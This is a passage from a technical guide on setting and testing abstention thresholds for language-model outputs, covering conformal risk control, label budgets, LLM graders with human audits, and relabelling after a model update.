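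Some methods, such as *COIN* (2025), skip the correction. *COIN* picks the most lenient threshold whose upper bound on the error rate meets the target. It argues that error typically rises as the threshold loosens, but this is not enough for a guarantee. With the useless score, the error rate also never falls as the threshold loosens, yet a lenient threshold can pass by luck after stricter ones have failed. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a related rule that also picks the most lenient threshold that looks safe.

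Their own method starts from a threshold that separate labels have already shown to be safe and loosens it only slightly. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the safe threshold releases half the outputs with an error rate of 4%. If the developer knew those figures exactly and had 500 further labels, the method could release at most 15 more of the 500 outputs, raising coverage by 3 percentage points.

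### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal risk control, which Gu and colleagues used to choose a threshold, allows more coverage because its guarantee is weaker. With a 5% limit and the example's 500 labels, it allows up to 24 errors, and the cut at 450 would pass.

The limit applies to wrong released outputs as a share of all inputs, including withheld ones, so the error rate among released outputs can be higher than the limit. In one experiment by Gu and colleagues, on competition mathematics with Qwen3-14B, a 5% limit held on average over 20 splits of the data. The system answered only 77% of the problems, so 6.5% of those answers were wrong. Without the method's small correction for sample size, wrong answers would have reached 5.6% of all problems. The guarantee is an average over the label sets that the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that lets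 the error rate exceed the limit. The exact tests described above control how often that happens.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar gap in two-class prediction. Conformal prediction produces a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%, and the paper's system releases a prediction only when the set has exactly one member. At 95%, 5% of all sets miss the right class. A set with both classes always contains the right one, so if no set is empty, all the errors are among the released predictions. If half the inputs get a single class, 10% of the released predictions are wrong.

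A system that withholds everything never violates a guarantee on precision. In one of Balaji's simulations, where the true error rates were known, the Bonferroni procedure found a passing threshold in only 0.5% of trials, and 52% of those thresholds missed the target. The overall failure rate was still below 0.3%, far under the permitted 10%. The misses were mostly small, typically exceeding the target by 4% to 12% of its value.

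The developer should therefore estimate beforehand how often the procedure will find any threshold. Balaji simulated the fixed-order method with scores of different quality, for a model that is wrong 16% of the time and a target error rate of 12%. At an AUROC of 0.76, the method usually found a threshold with about 200 labelled problems and released half the outputs with about 500. At 0.66, even 3,000 problems were too few to release half. Improving the score can reduce the number of labels needed more than any refinement of the test.

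### When new inputs differ from the test set

All these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. Balaji broke this assumption by setting thresholds on school mathematics and applying them to questions about science, common sense and logic. The error rate among released answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error rate among released answers was typically 94% of the rate among all answers to the new task, so abstaining barely reduced it.

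A change in the system can do the same damage without any change in the inputs. If the system starts to generate 32 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, it favors wrong answers that the score overrates. In Balaji's tests on two models, this raised the error rate among released answers to as much as 1.5 times the target, though the rate did not rise with the strongest scoring method on one model.

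### Signs that a rejector has failed

Coverage near zero has several possible causes, and the precision–coverage curve helps tell them apart. If precision rises steadily as coverage falls, the score works and the developer probably has too few labels to pass a strict test. If the curve is flat, the score does not separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Annotators who mark correct outputs as wrong can also drive coverage to zero. Coverage near 100% is fine if the predictor already meets the target, but otherwise it means the threshold is too lenient. Average coverage over repeated trials can hide both extremes. For example, Balaji found that the Bonferroni procedure tended either to withhold everything or to release a large share of the outputs.

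Precision can also be good overall but poor on one kind of input. Suppose 90 of the 450 released outputs in the earlier test contain statistics, and 12 of the 23 errors are among them. Their error rate is 13%, with an interval from 7% to 22%, while the other 360 outputs have an error rate of 3%. The overall error rate then depends on what share of the outputs contain statistics. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of question types and found that a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

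A separate threshold for each kind of input can fix this, but it takes more labels and lowers coverage. If the target error rate is 10% and a 10% chance of missing it is split evenly among five kinds, each kind needs at least 38 released outputs with no errors. On one set of science questions, the group thresholds of Salem and colleagues eliminated the violations for two of three models but lowered the share of answers released by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder set, one of those two models withheld every answer and the other still slightly exceeded the limit. The developer should choose the kinds before seeing the errors, because among many kinds a few will look bad by chance.

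A third failure, harder to see, is that the rejector may have learned only which topics are hard, as BlenderBot's calibrator perhaps did. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations after it had read a question but before it had written anything, and these could predict whether the answer would be correct. Score B in the earlier table would have this fault if the easy and hard halves were two topics, because it would release every error on the easy topic and withhold every correct answer on the hard one.

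The developer can detect this by computing AUROC only from pairs of correct and wrong outputs on the same topic. Score B's AUROC then falls from 0.73 to 0.50. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) made a similar comparison at constant question difficulty, over nine benchmarks and four models. Its estimator draws on past attempts at similar tasks. Over all attempts, the estimator's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of the models' stated confidence. At constant difficulty it was only 0.05 higher, so over a third of the advantage came from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

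It also helps to train a crude rejector on superficial cues alone and compare its performance with the real one's. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used only word frequencies and text lengths to predict whether a model's second attempt at a question was correct, and reached an AUROC of just 0.59. If the crude rejector does almost as well as the real one, the real one may be relying on the same cues.

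## What the labels cost and when they must be collected again

Training a rejector, setting its threshold and testing it all require correctness labels, and most of their cost is people's time. If people judge n outputs at t minutes each, earn w an hour and judge a share s of the outputs a second time, the cost is

n · (1 + s) · (t / 60) · w.

Mohri and colleagues labelled 2,000 outputs but did not report how long this took, only that some items took several minutes. The budget below assumes an average of three minutes per output and $50 an hour. The hourly rate is close to that in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. An expert's review of one piece of work there took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median US wages, or about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues add that median wages probably understate what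 such experienced people cost.

| Item | Judgements | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 2,000 | 100 | $5,000 |
| Second labels on one output in five | 400 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Final test | 630 | 31.5 | $1,575 |
| Total | 3,030 | 151.5 | $7,575 |

The final test assumes a 5% error target and a rejector whose true error rate is 3%. It needs labels only for released outputs, because the developer can measure coverage by counting.

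Second labels show how often annotators disagree and can reveal fatigue. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined a public set of image labels and found nine annotators who had passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their sessions. They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The equivalent mistake in labelling is marking a correct output as wrong, which does the most damage when the precision target is high. Shuffling the outputs prevents fatigue from affecting one kind of input more than the others.

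### The price of an error

At an 11% error rate, 100 hours of labelling finds 220 errors, or one every 27 minutes. These errors limit what the rejector can learn, because it learns by comparing wrong outputs with correct ones, and the smaller group makes the comparison imprecise. Take any feature of the outputs, such as their length, with the same standard deviation σ in both groups. The difference between the two group averages has a variance of

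σ² · (1/n_correct + 1/n_wrong).

With 1,780 correct outputs and 220 wrong ones, doubling the number of correct outputs lowers this variance by 5.5%, while doubling the number of wrong ones lowers it by 44.5%.

A better predictor makes each error more expensive to find:

| Error rate | Minutes per error found | Labels needed for 220 errors | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 27 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 5% | 60 | 4,400 | 220 |
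| 2% | 150 | 11,000 | 550 |
| 1% | 300 | 22,000 | 1,100 |

A predictor that is right 99% of the time already meets a 95% precision target without a rejector, so the last row matters only to a developer with a stricter target, such as 99.5%.

Severe errors are rarer still. Experts rated roughly 3% of the losing work by GPT-5, a 2025 model, as catastrophic. Patwardhan and colleagues defined catastrophic work as harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5's work beat the human expert's 39% of the time, so at most 61% of it lost and at most about 1.8% was catastrophic. At 109 minutes and $86 a review, finding one catastrophic output by random sampling would take about 100 hours and cost about $4,700, or more if some comparisons were ties.

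### Judging an output or writing the answer

*We don't need no bounding-boxes* (Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for people to help train a system that locates objects in photographs. People usually draw a box around each object, which took 26 seconds in an earlier study by other researchers, or 42 with quality control. In the 2016 paper, the system proposed a box and people judged only whether it was right. Each judgement took 1.6 seconds, which is 16 to 26 times faster than drawing.

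The time saved on the whole project was smaller, because the system had to propose another box each time a person rejected one. Judging took 5.8 hours, compared with 33 to 53 hours for drawing. Those times imply about 13,000 judgements for about 4,600 boxes, or nearly three per box. The resulting detector scored 45% on a standard measure of detection quality, compared with 51% for one trained on drawn boxes. A detector trained on only 5.8 hours of drawing would have scored 30% to 33%. A rejector needs just one judgement per output, so the larger saving applies to it.

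About 15% of the quick "yes" judgements and 8.5% of the quick "no" judgements were wrong, mostly on borderline boxes. These errors hardly affected the detector, but they would be serious for a rejector with a 95% precision target. If the released boxes were similar to these, up to 15% of them could be wrong even though people had approved every one.

Judging saves less time on long professional tasks. In GDPval, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt, a ratio of 3.7. At 109 minutes each, 2,000 labels would take about 3,600 hours and cost $172,000. The ratio is approximate because the experts estimated their own working times, while software recorded the review times, and each review compared two or more pieces of work.

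Labels that take a lot of time to collect can still be worth collecting if people would otherwise review every output. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates from the GDPval times that an expert who reviews everything can work at most 3.7 times faster than one without a model, however fast the model is. A rejector can exceed that limit because people don't review the outputs it releases. Each label takes one review and each released output saves one, so releasing 2,000 outputs saves as much time as collecting 2,000 labels takes, leaving aside the harm from released errors. Where people already review everything, collecting labels takes almost no extra work beyond recording their verdicts.

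Sometimes people can check an output only by doing the task themselves, as with the final figure of a long calculation. Writing down their answer then takes a few more seconds and provides a reference answer that can also grade later predictors. Even when judging is faster, people have to repeat it for every new predictor, whereas they write a reference answer once. At GDPval's ratio, writing takes less total time from the fourth predictor onwards. For the boxes, reaching that point takes between 17 and 27 predictors. Reusing reference answers works only if a program can reliably compare outputs with them, which is possible for boxes and short facts but not for rewritten sentences.

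Judging first can also waste time if a person must then redo every rejected output. With the GDPval times, reviewing a model's attempt saves time only if the expert accepts more than 109/404, or 27%, of the attempts. GPT-4o's work beat the expert's only 12.5% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert who tried the model first would work at 0.87 times the usual speed with GPT-4o and 1.12 times with GPT-5. Both models are now outdated, but the 27% threshold depends only on how long the expert takes to review an attempt and to do the task.

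### Choosing which outputs to label

A developer can find more errors in the same labelling time by favouring outputs that look doubtful. Suppose the predictor's score marks 4,000 of 20,000 unlabelled outputs as doubtful, and 35% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 16,000. The table compares a random sample of 2,000 with a selective one.

| | Outputs | Random labels | Errors found | Selective labels | Errors found | Weight |
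|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 4,000 | 400 | 140 | 1,000 | 350 | 4 |
| Others | 16,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 1,000 | 50 | 16 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,000 | 220 | 2,000 | 400 | |

Selective labelling lowers the labelling time per error found from 27 minutes to 15, but 20% of the labelled outputs are wrong, compared with 11% of all outputs. Perini, Giannuzzi and Davis (2023), in *How to Allocate your Label Budget*, warn that labels chosen this way give a biased estimate of performance and therefore a poor rejection threshold.

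For example, suppose one threshold would release the 16,000 other outputs and the better half of the doubtful ones, in which 25% are wrong. The true error rate among released outputs is 1,300 out of 18,000, or 7.2%. Among the selective labels it is 175 out of 1,500, or 11.7%, so a developer with an 8% target would wrongly reject this threshold. The remedy is to weight each label by one divided by the output's chance of selection. That chance is 1 in 4 for doubtful outputs and 1 in 16 for the others, which gives

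(50 × 16 + 125 × 4) / (1,000 × 16 + 500 × 4) = 1,300 / 18,000 = 7.2%.

The same weights can multiply the loss during training, but they matter less there. If the choice of which outputs to label depends only on information that the rejector also receives, it does not change η(x), the probability that a particular output is correct. A flexible enough rejector can then learn η(x) from those labels without weights. But discarding correct outputs after labelling them does change η(x).

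Weighting cannot correct for a kind of output that the developer never samples, so every output needs some chance of selection. Selective labels are also less useful for the final test. If the system releases only the 16,000 other outputs, the selective sample contains 1,000 of them instead of 1,600, and the standard error of their error rate rises from 0.54 to 0.69 percentage points. The final test should therefore use a random sample of released outputs.

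### Automatic graders with a human audit

A language model can grade outputs far more cheaply than people can. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat such grades as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining several prompts. Its own method includes the grader's error rates in the estimate. In the simplest version, the grader passes a share u of wrong outputs and fails a share v of correct ones. If it passes a share q of all outputs, the true share of correct outputs is

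(q − u) / (1 − u − v).

For the GPT-5 mini judge in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, v was 0.085 and u was below 0.01. A grader with v at 0.085 and u at 0.01 would pass 81.5% of outputs from a predictor that is right 89% of the time, and the formula recovers the 89% from that pass rate.

This corrects the average but not the individual labels, which a rejector learns from. People can correct those labels by checking every output that the grader fails and a random sample of those it passes. Out of 10,000 outputs, this grader would fail 1,089 of the 1,100 wrong ones and 756 correct ones, or about 1,845 in total. Checking them at three minutes each takes 92 hours, and checking 300 passed outputs takes another 15. In total, this takes about 6 minutes per error found, compared with 27 for a random sample of all outputs.

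The mistakes in the combined labels are also of the less harmful kind. People overturn the grader's false alarms, which brings v close to zero and leaves the 1% of errors that the grader missed.

Nie and colleagues use a similar filter for a related purpose. Their system discards mathematical solutions that are probably wrong, so that experts can spend their time finding the rare valid ones. If a share p of solutions is valid, and the filter discards a share T of the invalid solutions and F of the valid ones, the number of reviews per valid solution found is

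1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F)).

On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, Nie and colleagues allowed the filter to lose at most 5% of valid solutions. Voting among a language model's repeated judgements discarded 38% of the invalid solutions. Searching for specific errors and checking each one discarded 70%, or 90% with a specially trained checker. If 5% of solutions were valid, experts would need 20 reviews per valid solution without a filter, 13.3 with voting, 6.9 with the error search and 3.1 with the trained checker. Nie and colleagues measured the 5% limit on the same problems, so a developer with new material would need some labels to set the filter.

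Graders are less reliable on work that experts find hard to judge. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71%, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. Suppose a grader catches only 70% of errors and wrongly fails 20% of correct outputs. People checking the outputs it fails would still find an error about every 10 minutes, but the 30% of errors it misses would enter the training data labeled as correct. A sample of 300 passed outputs would contain about 13 of these errors, enough to reveal the problem.

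The audit should cover each kind of output separately. When Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade answers in five subjects, its estimate of a model's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the human estimate in four subjects but off by 14.5 points in philosophy. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was off by only 2.3 points in philosophy. Auditing passed outputs also matters because the rejector is often a language model too, and may miss the same errors as the grader.

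### Dividing the budget between predictor and rejector

The same money could instead buy labels that improve the predictor. Perini and colleagues studied this choice in anomaly detection, where a system looks for unusual events such as machine failures. They used labels on doubtful examples to improve the detector and labels on random examples to set its rejection threshold. In each round, their method measured how much the latest labels for each purpose had changed the detector's predictions or rejections, and assigned the next batch to the purpose with the larger change.

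Over 18 datasets, this mixed strategy had an average cost of 0.043 per example, compared with 0.055 when all the labels were used to train the detector and 0.054 when all were used to set the threshold. The best choice depended on the detector. The threshold-only strategy did best on three datasets where the detector's average AUROC was only 0.57, so further training labels were doing little good. On five others, where the average was 0.88, using all the labels for the detector did about as well as the mixed strategy or better. One weakness of the method is that it rewards any change in the system's decisions, including a change for the worse.

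It also doesn't carry over directly to correctness labels. Perini and colleagues' labels give the true class of each example, so they stay valid when the detector changes. Correctness labels describe the outputs of one predictor, so they would go out of date in every round of alternating between the two sides. It is better to finish improving the predictor and freeze it before paying for correctness labels.

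*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for training in stages. It considers a system that passes some inputs to a human expert, where many inputs are labeled with their true class but few also have the expert's own answer. Staged training uses all the labeled inputs for the predictor and keeps the few with expert answers for the rejector, which decides which inputs to pass on. Joint training can use only the inputs that have both. If the family of predictors contains the best possible one, the paper's error bound can be lower for staged training than for joint training.

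A developer can see how much the rejector and the predictor each limit coverage by comparing the system's coverage with the highest possible at the same precision. In the sentence-rewriting study, the rejector trained at c = 0.05 covered 88.1% of inputs, and the highest possible coverage was 93.8%. A perfect rejector would therefore have added 5.7 percentage points, and the remaining 6.2 would have required a better predictor.

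### After the predictor changes

According to Mohri and colleagues, one disadvantage of hand labelling is that labels collected for one predictor can't be reused for another. A label stays true of the output that a person judged, but an updated predictor may produce a different output for the same input. It may also make new kinds of mistakes, or stop making the ones that the rejector learned to detect.

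Old labels can still help if the rejector receives the output as well as the input. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, an estimator trained on answers from eight models had an AUROC of 0.876 on answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight. An estimator trained on about 10,000 of Phi-3-mini's own answers had 0.853. On Qwen3-32B, also not among the eight, the general estimator had 0.877 and the one trained on that model's own answers had 0.876. Kapoor and colleagues' transfer experiment also suggests that old labels can help. However, the general estimator was trained on eight times as many examples as each model-specific one, so a developer with 2,000 labels from a single old predictor should expect worse results.

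Transfer to a new task was weaker. When the general estimator trained on exam questions was applied to trivia, it still ranked answers well, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for an estimator trained on trivia. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia labels, about 700 answers, reduced the error to 0.031. All these labels came from an automatic judge with access to reference answers.

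After updating the predictor, the developer should test the old rejector before deciding how much to relabel. The test uses the new predictor's outputs on a fresh random sample of perhaps 400 inputs. People label all of these outputs, including those the old rejector would withhold, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. The developer then compares precision, coverage and AUROC with their values before the update.

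| Result on the fresh sample | What to do |
|---|---|
| All three are about the same | Keep the rejector and its threshold |
| Precision or coverage has changed, but AUROC has not | Keep the rejector and set a new threshold |
| AUROC has fallen | Label more outputs and retrain on old and new labels together |

A sample of this size can detect only large changes. About 150 released outputs are enough to detect a fall in precision from 95% to 90% four times out of five, but detecting a fall to 93% as reliably takes about 820. When retraining, the developer should set aside some of the new labels to check whether the old ones help, and should set the threshold using only new labels.

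Some old labels may still apply after the predictor is updated. Suppose the new predictor gives exactly the same output as before on 1,400 of the 2,000 labelled inputs, and 84 of those outputs are wrong. People then label 200 of the 600 changed outputs and find 26 errors, for an estimated 78 errors among all 600. The estimated error rate is (84 + 78) / 2,000, or 8.1%, and the labelling takes 10 hours instead of 100. This shortcut is invalid if the update included training on the same inputs, and it saves little time if most of the outputs differ by a word or two.

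New labels may also come from new annotators. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks graded by human experts, warns that a different group of graders would produce different numbers. It adds that, as the organisation loses access to the original experts, extending the benchmark to newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study. A developer can distinguish the effect of new annotators from a change in the predictor by mixing some old outputs into the new batch, for example 50 that the previous annotators passed and 50 that they failed. Judging these 100 outputs again takes five hours. If the new annotators fail five of the 50 passed outputs, they are probably stricter, and precision will seem to fall even if the predictor is as good as before.

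### Feedback only on released outputs

Once the system is in use, its users may report which outputs are right or wrong, and this feedback can replace some paid labelling. But users see only released outputs, so, as with Cursor's code suggestions, their feedback can identify bad outputs that the rejector released but not good ones that it withheld. Mou and colleagues describe the reverse situation, in which a system passes some inputs to an expert and can observe the expert's accuracy only on those inputs. Between these observations, the system must rely on the most recent result.

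Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a month, the rejection cost is c = 0.05, and the rejector relies on the observed error rate for each kind of output. One kind accounts for 1,000 outputs a month and is correct 98% of the time, so the system should release it. By bad luck, 3 of the 50 training labels for this kind were errors. The observed error rate is therefore 6%, above the 5% limit, so the system withholds all 1,000 outputs, including about 980 correct ones. This adds as much expected loss each month as releasing 30 extra errors, and it continues indefinitely because no new labels are added to the original 50.

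If a kind of output has a true error rate of 2%, a sample of 50 will contain three or more errors by chance about 8% of the time, so the system would permanently withhold about eight of every 100 such kinds. Later feedback can add to that number, because an unlucky run of errors can push a kind that the system currently releases over the limit, and the system then gets no more evidence about that kind.

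Releasing a random 5% of the withheld outputs fixes this. The kind of output in the example then gets 50 new labels a month, with one error among them on average. After one month, there is a 74% chance that the observed error rate over all 100 labels is below 5%. After two months, the chance is 95%. On average, the trial releases do no net harm here, because these outputs should have been released anyway.

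Releasing withheld outputs does more harm when the rejector was right to withhold them. Suppose the system also withholds 1,000 outputs a month of another kind, of which 30% are wrong. Releasing 5% of these would show users about 15 errors a month. If that is unacceptable, people can review the sample without releasing it. Reviewing 5% of all 2,000 withheld outputs means 100 judgements, or five hours a month at three minutes each.

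The developer has to weight these labels too, because each sampled output stands for 20 withheld ones. Suppose users report 240 errors among the 8,000 released outputs, and reviewers find 16 errors among the 100 sampled ones. Adding the counts without weights gives an error rate of 256 out of 8,100, or 3.2%. With the weights, it is 240 + 16 × 20 = 560 out of 10,000, or 5.6%, which is the predictor's true error rate in this example.

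Sampling more heavily near the threshold makes trial releases less harmful. Releasing an output with a 93% chance of being correct raises the expected loss by 0.02, compared with 0.45 for an output with a 50% chance. The developer might release 20% of the withheld outputs close to the threshold and 2% of the rest, and weight them by 5 and 50 respectively. The lower rate should never be zero, because a rejector can also be badly wrong about outputs far below its threshold.
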